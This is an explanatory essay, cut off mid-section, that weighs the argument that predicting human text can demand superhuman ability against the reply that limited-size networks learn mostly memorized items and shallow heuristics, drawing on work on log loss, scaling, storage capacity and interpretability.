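# The objection that text predictors learn shallow heuristics, not superhuman inference

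## The argument that predicting text can demand more than writing it

A large language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one mostly by running it over text that people wrote and adjusting it until its predictions improve. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have argued for several years about whether such a program can outdo the people who wrote the text. Some make the superhuman-prediction argument, which holds that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so training on human text keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Sceptics give the heuristics reply, which holds that the training target settles little, because a network of limited size will tend to pick up memorized facts and a great many simple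 rules before anything deeper.

### Tokens, parameters and the log loss

The pieces of text are tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, as Sebastian Raschka's *next token prediction* explains. The targets for prediction are the same sequence shifted by one position, so each token is the target for the tokens before it and nobody has to label the text.

The program is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The operations are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. One run from input text to next-token probabilities is called a forward pass. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, so the network takes as many sequential steps to predict a token in a nursery rhyme as to predict one in the last line of a difficult calculation.

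Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares walk through a single training step in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors, then continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model gives a probability of 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to everything else. The next word is "normal". The penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Here it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", the penalty would have been about 0.36. The penalty is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 100 percent, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

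Gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The last layer gives each candidate token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The push on each score is the correct probability (1 for the token that came next, 0 for the others) minus the probability the model gave, multiplied by a small step size. In this example, before that multiplication, the push is up by 0.8 for "normal", down by 0.7 for "elevated" and down by 0.1 for all the other tokens combined. The same calculation carries the correction back through the layers to the parameters that produced the scores. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. Chatbots get further training, from human feedback or by reinforcement learning, but the superhuman-prediction argument concerns the base model.

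### The floor under the loss

The loss on one word means little. The average over many words splits exactly into two parts. Write $p(w)$ for the true probability that word $w$ comes next in a given context, and $q(w)$ for the model's probability. Then

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The left side is the expected log loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty left over for a reader who knows the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose half of all reports that begin like the one above continue with "normal" and half with "elevated". With its predictions of 70 and 20 percent, the model's average loss is then 0.98, of which 0.69 is entropy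 and 0.29 is the model's error.

This is standard information theory, and work on how language models improve with size relies on it. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls the second term "excess entropy" and notes that no model can achieve a loss below the first term, the entropy. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the entropy depends only on the data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this minimum loss with that of the best possible predictor; more parameters and more training data do not change it.

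The equation does not depend on human ability. A model that predicts exactly as well as a clever person still has a positive second term wherever the text contains a regularity that the person misses, and its loss can keep falling until it has used every such regularity. Entropy also does not depend on how hard a token is to compute. If the next token follows from the earlier ones by a calculation, its entropy is zero, even if the calculation would take every computer on Earth a million years. Any loss on that token is error that the model could, in principle, remove.

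(How much removable error remains is another matter, and nobody can read it off a loss curve. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* points out, a model's loss on a word does not reveal how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. Finding out takes human judgement about the text.)

### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Yudkowsky used several examples to argue that predicting text can demand more than writing it, using "GPTs" to mean language models of this kind in general. In one example, he supposed that the internet contains a list of triples, each giving the product of two primes followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest, and no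 published method can do that in a practical time if the primes are large enough. If the list always gives the smaller prime first, the product completely determines what follows, so the entropy there is zero and all of the model's loss is error.

His next example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a short scrambled string. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is infeasible. To predict the plaintext on a page that lists each hash first, a model would have to break the function. Yudkowsky contrasted this with training in which a network only has to produce text that a second network cannot distinguish from real text. That generator could pick a phrase, hash it, and print the hash before the phrase. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued similarly that a program simulating a coin flip need only come up heads half the time,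 which is much easier than predicting the toss of an actual coin.

Yudkowsky immediately conceded that no GPT would factor products of large primes. These cases illustrate the argument clearly, but they are all or nothing. Although a lower loss exists, a network that gets slightly better at reversing a hash barely reduces its loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

The results section of a scientific paper can be harder to predict than to write. The researchers ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, while the model has to assign probabilities to the results before reading them. Some of what happened is noise, which no predictor can remove. The rest reflects how the world works, and even a little knowledge of that improves the predictions immediately. News stories are similar. Yudkowsky quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text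 means learning to predict the processes that cast the text as their shadow.

Other texts are hard to predict because they took a long time to write. An author may spend days on a page, while the model gets one forward pass per token, which Yudkowsky put at 200 steps in sequence "or however many layers it's got". Its only working space beyond that pass is what it computed at earlier positions. A model could therefore need superhuman speed to predict these texts, even if it knows nothing their authors did not.

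People also make mistakes when they talk, and an observer who knows a speaker well may foresee which ones. Doing so reliably often requires knowing both the right answer and how the speaker tends to depart from it. An actress playing the speaker would reproduce the errors without being prone to them, so error-filled output is poor evidence of an error-prone predictor. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, replying in the comments, thought this example much weaker than it looks. Kulveit argued that some errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict them is often to emulate the process that produced them, which takes no more ability than the speaker has. The other errors are random, and so no more predictable than lottery numbers. That seems right for many everyday slips, but it doesn't address cases where a model can detect that a speaker has gone wrong.

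Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes an earlier, shorter version of the argument with one example. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People typed or pasted those games onto the internet, but a model that predicts the moves well has to play at Stockfish's level. Nardo argues that the whole universe writes the text on the internet, and people are only the part of it that touches the keyboard. The post counts the model as having learned chess if either its weights contain a chess engine or someone could write a very short and fast chess program that plays the model's prediction of the next move in a Stockfish game.

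Titotal, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, asked what happens if the engine games are removed from the training data. A model trained only on human games would keep getting better at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves, which takes a brilliant understanding of chess, but Stockfish would still beat it easily. Another reader, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the record of a game lists the winner before the first move, a good enough predictor could play above the level of its sources when told in advance that its side wins. Titotal's point still qualifies the argument, because log loss rewards matching the source, and a predictor may have abilities that its ordinary output never shows.

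In July 2026 the newsletter AGI Friday retold the argument in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using the example of doctors who write case histories for a disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors record this without explaining it. A weak model guesses "fever" because the word tends to appear near "cough". The newsletter argues that to keep improving, a model must at some point build a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. The claim about the weak model is plainly correct. A sceptic will dispute that a better model must build a theory, since a longer list of word associations also improves the guess, at least for a while.

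### "Harder than being an actual human"

Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's essay concerned one sentence near the end that presented it as a mathematical truth that the GPT training task is "harder than being an actual human". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than people, but he did not find the comparison "totally meaningful". He argued that a model can keep improving at prediction more or less indefinitely, and that GPT-4, then the leading model, was very far from the limit. He added that if perfect scores are to be compared, perfect genetic fitness (the target of human evolution) is probably harder to reach than a nearly perfect log loss.

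He compared this to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense this game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a program trained on the game wins a third of the time, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

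Kulveit objected that the sentence compares things of different types. Brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and with no limit on the performance required, that task is as hard as predicting the internet. Comparing the tasks' difficulty requires setting a level of performance for each, and then neither is clearly harder, because people would fail to match GPT-4 at its task and GPT-4 would fail to match people at theirs.

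Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He said the essay was an answer to people who say that a system trained to imitate human text can't get any smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong but still denied that the disputed sentence helps to show it. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader called the exchange a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Another took the sentence to mean only that the task is harder than doing it as well as a human does, which is true of practically every task, including chess and computing digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

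The critics have the stronger case against the claim that predicting text is harder than writing it, but the argument barely depends on that claim. Imitation does not cap ability if the training text contains even one regularity that people miss and a model could use.

### From incentive to outcome

But the argument concludes only that the task of predicting text has no ceiling at the human level, not that a particular model will exceed that level. Computing digits of pi has no such ceiling either, but it doesn't follow that a particular student will reach the millionth digit. The argument's proponents mostly acknowledge this limit. Nardo's post explicitly does not predict that GPT-N will learn superhuman chess, since the architecture may not be able to hold a good chess engine. Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text does not rule this out. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their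 companion page that they do not know whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific and technological progress.

A model might become very capable partly by copying human reasoning. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. One can ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability consists of human reasoning steps it has learned to copy. Christiano thought that in the limit a model would have almost no use for the copied steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the question has to be answered by experiment.

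We can also infer little about how a model works from what it was trained to do. Scott Alexander makes this point against people who dismiss the models as mere next-token predictors, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The point is a good one, but it also means that the training target does not show whether a model's workings are shallow or deep.

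One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no relevance in it. The commenter granted that a perfect predictor would have to be very smart, but saw "literally no reason" to think that existing architectures could get that good at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of training text. The objection goes too far, because a model can surpass humans at some kind of prediction while remaining far from perfect. The worry about size is harder to dismiss. A network has a limited number of parameters and layers, as Kulveit stressed, and a given drop in the loss counts the same whether it comes from a memorized date, a rule of thumb about which words follow "serum", or a theory of liver disease.

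## The heuristics reply, and what it means by heuristic, algorithm and search

A network with limited room will tend to lower its loss in whatever way is cheapest to learn. The heuristics reply builds on this thought, and has five steps:

1. A network has a limited number of parameters and layers, so it cannot do everything that would lower its loss.
2. Predictions that take superhuman ability are rare, so getting them right lowers the average loss very little.
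3. Gradient descent picks up large, easy reductions in loss before small, difficult ones.
4. A trained network therefore consists mostly of memorized items and heuristics, cheap rules that each work on a limited range of inputs.
5. So the network will not acquire the superhuman inference that perfect prediction would need.

Step 4, the mechanism claim, is about what is inside the model, and step 5, the ceiling claim, is about what it can do. Step 5 follows from step 4 only if a very large collection of shallow rules cannot predict better than humans do. Some people who accept the mechanism claim reject that premise.

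### Who holds which steps

The argument begins with Kulveit's comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Kulveit wrote that neither people nor language models predict with unlimited resources, so they have to put their limited computation where it reduces prediction error most. When a text introduces a list of random numbers, a model could in principle try to work out how the writer came up with them, but that would be a terrible use of its capacity. Kulveit called GPT-4 superhuman in breadth and guessed that it had developed some algorithms on its own and absorbed others from the reasoning in human text. Kulveit did not conclude that limited computation puts a ceiling on what models can do.

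A stronger version describes the model as a giant lookup table of small circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation. Each circuit is shallow because a forward pass has a limited number of layers, and an equally shallow process chooses among the circuits from surface features of the problem. Circuits can use one another's results, so together they can do much more than they could separately. If this is right, a model with a hard problem should try one ready-made approach after another, and seldom build a new one from what went wrong with the last. It is less clear that this would put a ceiling on the model's abilities, because a model that writes a chain of thought (intermediate text before its answer) runs a forward pass for every token of it and can carry out a great many shallow steps in sequence.

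*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* accepts that text predictors run on heuristics but rejects the claim that this keeps them from superhuman inference. The post describes a heuristic as a local, simple function that a person could interpret, such as a logical test, a sum or a lookup. Every layer contains many heuristics, and later layers work on their results. A network generalizes when it combines its heuristics in ways that never came up in training. The post allows that models may search and plan, but expects the searching and planning to consist of heuristics too. It then argues that if larger models are more powerful because they have more heuristics and more combinations of them, nobody can currently say where the limit of heuristics lies. The author is less confident of this argument, which is reasonable because sceptics and believers disagree about whether larger models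 gain only more heuristics.

The mechanism claim also appears in ordinary machine learning research. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) attributes current models' "reliance on surface-level heuristics" to learning facts and skills from the same text at the same time. It proposes a warm-up on abstract, structured data, which improved later training on several kinds of ordinary data. If that diagnosis is right, the shallowness comes partly from the usual training data and is not a fixed property of the networks.

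The worry dates back at least to 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. That year, the essay *scaling hypothesis* argued that ever larger networks trained on prediction would become ever more intelligent. It listed as one reason for doubt that a model might keep absorbing literal facts and never reach abstraction. GPT-3's performance persuaded the author to set that doubt aside.

### What a rare skill is worth

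Arithmetic with invented numbers shows how strong the claim that rare predictions add little is. (Losses here are in bits, which use base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units in the ammonia example.) Suppose a rule of grammar applies to one token in 20 and saves half a bit each time. It lowers the average loss by 0.5/20, or 0.025 bits per token.

Suppose that once in 10 billion tokens the text contains a product of two primes followed by one of its twelve-digit factors. Guessing the factor blind adds about 40 bits of loss, and a model that could factor the product would avoid all of it. That would lower the average loss by 40/10,000,000,000, or 0.000000004 bits per token. The grammar rule lowers it by about six million times as much.

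*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a more realistic example. In a sentence about a woman called Janelle, a model that picks between "he" and "she" at random wastes one bit on the pronoun. Averaged over the sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, for a mistake that no human reader would miss. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died saves less than 0.0001 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur takes a model from 8 bits per character to about 5. The essay concluded that "the last bits are deepest", so a model that got down to them would have to understand what it was reading. A sceptic can accept these figures and still doubt that the model gets that far.

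Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, proved an exact version of the point for a simplified network. The network learns a mixture of tasks. Task $k$ turns up with frequency $\pi_k$, and its loss depends on several features, of which feature $j$ accounts for an amount $\lambda_{k,j}$. The network has room for only $N$ features in all. Its loss is lowest when it keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, where

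$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

and the remaining loss is the sum of the utilities it had to leave out. A network that is too small therefore never learns a sufficiently rare task, however long it trains, even if it could easily have learned that task alone. The same network shows how this happens during training. A small one makes a little progress whenever the rare task appears, and then loses it as updates for commoner tasks overwrite the change.

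The group then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. Task frequency ranged from about a thousand instances per training batch to one instance per ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks, and they also got unseen instances right, so they had done more than memorize. This is good support for the first three steps of the reply, and it also means that any ceiling those steps imply will rise as models grow.

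Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already described how it might rise. They supposed that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, and that models learn the most frequently used pieces first. If the $n$th piece comes up with frequency proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some positive $\alpha$, and every piece reduces the loss by the same amount when it comes up, then a model that has learned the first $n$ pieces has a removable loss roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This has the same form as the smooth power laws that researchers observe as models grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, a skill that comes up a million times less often than another is ten thousand times further down the list, but a model with enough capacity and data would still learn it.

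One weakness of the factoring example is that it treats the ability to factor as useful for nothing else. Suppose one procedure could handle a million different kinds of prediction, each as rare as factoring and each losing as many bits without the procedure. Learning it would then save 1,000,000 × 0.000000004, or 0.004 bits per token. That is about a sixth of what the grammar rule saves, so a network that learns the rule may well learn the procedure too. Factoring is a poor candidate for such a procedure. Better candidates are checking whether two statements are consistent and keeping track of a quantity through a long chain of steps.

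Huang and colleagues excluded this possibility by assuming in their theorem that every task has its own features. If two tasks depended on the same feature, its utility would be $\pi_1\lambda_1 + \pi_2\lambda_2$, and a feature that served enough rare tasks would outrank one that served a single common task. So the claim that hard predictions add little to the average loss holds only where those predictions have little in common, and much of the dispute is about whether hard cases share a procedure.

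Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for shared procedures in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the training text. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and estimated how much every document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. (The exact method would be to remove the document and train the model again, which nobody can afford to do 5 million times, so they used an approximation.)

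A document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others too, whatever the numbers. A similar pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. For factual questions, the models mostly drew on different documents for each question. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for that question 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when they were somewhere in the sample.

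So training can find a procedure that different cases share. But Ruis and colleagues found this sharing within one kind of problem, such as between one slope calculation and another. The models could already solve these problems reliably and wrote out their steps, and the influential documents often spelled out the method in formulas or code. The superhuman-prediction argument needs procedures that no document spells out, and this experiment provides no evidence about those. *scaling hypothesis* suggests looking for them in problems that are neither common nor very rare, and that resemble one another without being too much alike, because these reward a general method. It suggests that common problems get specialized rules, while for very rare ones a model may do no better than memorize the answer.

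### Four points on a scale

Memorization means storing the answer to a particular training item, which doesn't help with new items. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and works on a limited range of inputs, but gives a wrong answer or none outside it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give an example from Llama 3 8B, a language model made by Meta. One of its neurons (small units of the network) becomes active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. A general algorithm is one compact procedure that gives right answers over a whole class of inputs, including unseen ones. Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them and returning the best.

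Along this scale, each stored piece covers more new ground, and using it usually takes more computation. A memorized answer covers one case and costs almost nothing to look up. A search program can be short and still handle positions that nobody has ever seen, but it has to do a lot of work each time. (Search is strictly one kind of general algorithm. It gets its own place because it needs so many steps, and a forward pass has few.)

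The distinction between memorization and a general algorithm makes sense only relative to a class of inputs larger than the training set. A child who has learned the times table up to 9 × 9 has memorized 81 answers. The table fails at 12 × 13, so it is plainly memorization if the class is all whole numbers. But if the class is only the digits from 1 to 9, the table gives the right answer for every pair, as a general algorithm would. No unseen inputs remain, so nothing in the child's answers could reveal a difference.

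Adding by columns and carrying digits is clearly a general algorithm, and it uses a memorized table. The table has 200 entries, covering ten possible top digits, ten bottom digits, and a carry or no carry. The procedure is general because it uses the same entries for every column. A network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step forever, so it might add perfectly for as many columns as its layers allow and then fail. It seems fair to call that a general algorithm with a limit on length, since the limit comes from the number of layers, not from which sums appeared in training.

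A chess opening book lists positions with a good reply to each, and following it takes only memory. But the replies come from long analysis by strong players and, now, from engines that searched millions of positions. With a good book, a mediocre player can play a dozen moves far above their own level without searching at all, but has to find their own moves once the opponent plays something the book doesn't cover. Strong moves are therefore weak evidence that the player searched during the game.

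Leela, a neural network that plays chess, is a real case near the border between heuristics and search. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* refers to a debate over whether the part of Leela that proposes moves looks several moves ahead. That part may have a general ability to look ahead, or it may have learned many separate patterns that each span several moves. The post reaches no conclusion about which is true, and suggests that either could be described as heuristics.

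### The objection that everything is a bag of heuristics

With enough rules, one can describe any computation as a collection of heuristics. Column addition, for instance, is equivalent to a collection with one rule for every pair of numbers. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* calls this the hypothesis's biggest weakness, because with "an infinite bag size" the hypothesis is consistent with anything a future system might do. In that form, the hypothesis can't support a limit on any system's abilities.

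The post's answer is that people must be able to understand the pieces. Its guess is that a single forward pass might divide into between a thousand and a million of them. That makes the hypothesis testable, but whether people can follow a computation has little to do with how powerful it is. The mechanism claim is relevant to ability only if it predicts behavior that a general algorithm would not produce, and there are at least four places to look for such behavior.

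One is behaviour outside the training range. Take the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, where $n$ a's are followed by $n$ b's. A learner that counts can handle any $n$, while one that has learned only the common strings can handle only their lengths. A neural network trained to learn such languages quickly had appeared to do about as well as a model that infers explicit grammars, but the score covered only the 25 most frequent strings. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) tested longer strings and found that, beyond a certain $n$, the network could no longer predict where the string ends.

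*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) varied the training data instead. It tested systematicity, the ability to use a known word in any role the grammar allows, even if the learner has met the word only once and on its own. Slight changes to the mix of invented languages in training produced networks that plainly lacked this ability. Neither kind of failure proves that a network uses heuristics, since a general algorithm can also fail when a problem needs more layers than the network has. But a lack of layers doesn't easily explain failures that follow the frequencies in the training data.

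Another sign is how fast the set of rules has to grow as inputs get longer. Memorizing the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers takes about a million entries, and for four digits it takes about a hundred million. Column addition needs 200 entries at any length. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 197,281 ways to play the first two moves on each side. An opening book has to grow along with these numbers, while a search program stays the same length and takes longer to run. *scaling hypothesis* uses this to argue that memorization must eventually do worse than a general method. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take, but not every sum on the internet. A collection of heuristics grows more slowly than a table of answers, so the argument is weaker against heuristics than against memorization.

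A general algorithm also tends to compute something once and use it in many places, whereas separate heuristics each work from the input. For example, Huang and colleagues added an artificial task to their training text in which the model had to compare two of 100 arbitrary tokens with a hidden order. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model that only stored the answer for each pair it had seen could not use those answers for the rest. Models that learned the task instead represented each token's position in the order. The researchers found a single direction in the models' first-layer activity along which the tokens lay in order, and showed that the models' answers depended on it.

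The most direct test is to change something inside the network while it runs. If a network that adds has an internal variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from another sum should change the next column by exactly one, whatever the digits are. If the network relies on heuristics, disabling one of them should cause errors on the sums it covers and leave most others unaffected. Nikankin and colleagues tested the second prediction by switching off the neurons for one heuristic at a time and comparing the model's accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic with its accuracy on other problems. They concluded that an unordered collection of heuristics accounts for most of the model's accuracy in arithmetic.

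*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* acknowledges that simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures. The published evidence therefore probably leans towards heuristics, regardless of what networks actually contain.

### Why matching behaviour cannot settle the mechanism

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that a low enough loss does not guarantee the right behaviour, let alone the right algorithm. They also used strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test text. A model could still respect the first rule by adding two b's, or it could do something else. The choice doesn't affect the expected loss, which weights each term by the true probability of the text, because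 that probability is zero here.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on these strings. When they gave it prompts that broke the second rule, its completions followed the first rule 43.7 percent of the time. They then trained two more models, pushing one towards following the first rule and the other away from it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. So the 43.7 percent must come from inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

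Reizinger and colleagues proved that a version of the problem remains even when every string has at least a tiny probability, a condition closer to real text. They started from an idealized source of text for which a perfect predictor is capable of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For any margin of loss, however small, some model comes within that margin of perfect prediction but gets the answer wrong on sufficiently long prompts. It matches the source everywhere except on a few long sequences, which are so rare that the errors add almost nothing to its loss.

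This supports the sceptics' view that the training objective determines little about what a model learns. It doesn't support their ceiling claim, though, because a loss that doesn't require an ability in rare cases doesn't rule it out either.

Even a complete record of a network's behaviour would not determine its mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a sequence of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The group then looked for the smallest set of internal units in each network that carried the odd-or-even information. A set qualified if replacing its values with those from another sequence changed the output to match that sequence's answer more than 90 percent of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen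 and four in one.

Language models differ in the same way. To work out which person in a sentence receives something, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), while five models with the same design but different random starting values needed two. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how small models handle words with several meanings, warns that networks with the same design and training data may learn different mechanisms for the same ability.

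He and colleagues also built two systems whose outputs, at a fixed delay, depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, although one contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay gives no evidence about which is which, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The group then studied seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, writing down claims in advance, such as that a certain number of attention heads is enough for a certain task. Interventions confirmed 220 of the 223 claims at a set error rate. These results show that experiments can establish which parts of a network carry a piece of information, but they do not show what procedure the network uses to compute it.

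Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions can also fail to determine which procedure a network uses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many different parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Two incompatible algorithms each scored perfectly when tested with interventions, and each fitted the network in several places.

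That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct description of a network, but it matters less for the mechanism claim. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so, like the times table, it has no unseen cases on which a heuristic and a general algorithm could give different answers. Where such cases exist, researchers can test whether an explanation predicts both the effects of interventions and the network's behavior on inputs much longer than any in its training data. An explanation that passes both tests is much less likely to fit by accident.

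## Limited storage: when a network memorizes and when it generalizes

According to the heuristics reply, a network's limited size leads it to memorize items and learn simple rules. For memorized items, this inference seems backwards. Each one takes up storage and covers only one case, so a network short of storage should memorize few of them. Checking this requires knowing how much a network can store and what training produces when the text contains far more than that.

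### Measuring storage with random strings

Ordinary text makes storage hard to measure, because a correct completion can come from memory or from a general ability. A model that gives the right 31-digit number for 2 to the power of 100 may have seen the number before, or may have worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got round this by training small transformers on strings with nothing in them to work out. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carried 11 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 2,048), and a string carried 704. No rule predicts such strings, so a model can only get its loss on a training set below 704 bits per string by remembering the strings. For $N$ strings $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the number of memorized bits is

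$$M = 704\,N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 q(s_i)\bigr),$$

where $q(s_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole string. The sum is simply the model's total log loss in bits. A model that guesses uniformly has $M=0$, and one that knows every string perfectly has $M=704N$.

The group trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets. Models with enough capacity memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, $M$ levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

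Other methods give lower figures. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), an earlier measurement with individual facts found 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each one 100 times. By comparison, a model training on 36,000 of the random strings would have seen each one more than 50,000 times. Most web pages appear only a few times in training, so a language model probably stores less of them than 3.6 bits per parameter would suggest.

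### Storage compared with the training text

Morris and colleagues mention a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 28.8 billion bits. If each token takes 10 bits to store, the training text needs 150 trillion bits, about 5,000 times what the model can hold.

The figure of 10 bits per token is an assumption, and probably too high, since a model that knows some grammar has less left to store about each token. But even at 1 bit per token, the text would be about 500 times too large to store. The gap is smaller for models trained on less text per parameter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives 7 to 20 tokens per parameter as the most efficient use of computing power for training. At 20 tokens and 10 bits each, the text still comes to 200 bits per parameter, more than 50 times the storage available.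 Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train on far more text, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

*Forgetting in Language Models* also reports an experiment on a full network. A model with only 6 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and then on new text. It could not reach a low loss on both the old and new text, so it learned the new text at the expense of the old. Larger models that started from the same loss forgot less.

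A network therefore can't store the whole web, but it can store selected passages. Frequency matters for these as it does for skills, so it is worth storing a licence notice that appears on a million pages but almost never a forum post that appears once. Facts also take a lot of storage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

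Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text with duplicates removed. They measured memorization as the information a model stored about its training passages beyond what a larger, better-trained model could predict. Memorization rose as the training set grew, then fell. Loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and the shared information also helps it predict new text.

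Another test measured how often the models could exactly complete a passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages at nearly the same rate as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from generalization.

But generalization in this sense includes anything that lowers the loss on unseen text, from a narrow rule, such as a table of words that tend to follow "serum", to a theory of liver disease. If each narrow rule took 1,000 bits, 28.8 billion bits could hold 28.8 million of them. So although the storage limit is strong evidence against wholesale memorization, it is hardly any evidence against a very large collection of heuristics.

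### A network can have room to memorize and still generalize

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the idea that a network memorizes whenever it has room and learns a rule only when it runs out. They used division modulo a prime number $p$, in which whole numbers wrap round at $p$ like the hours on a clock. (With $p=7$, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which wraps round to 3.) They trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half.

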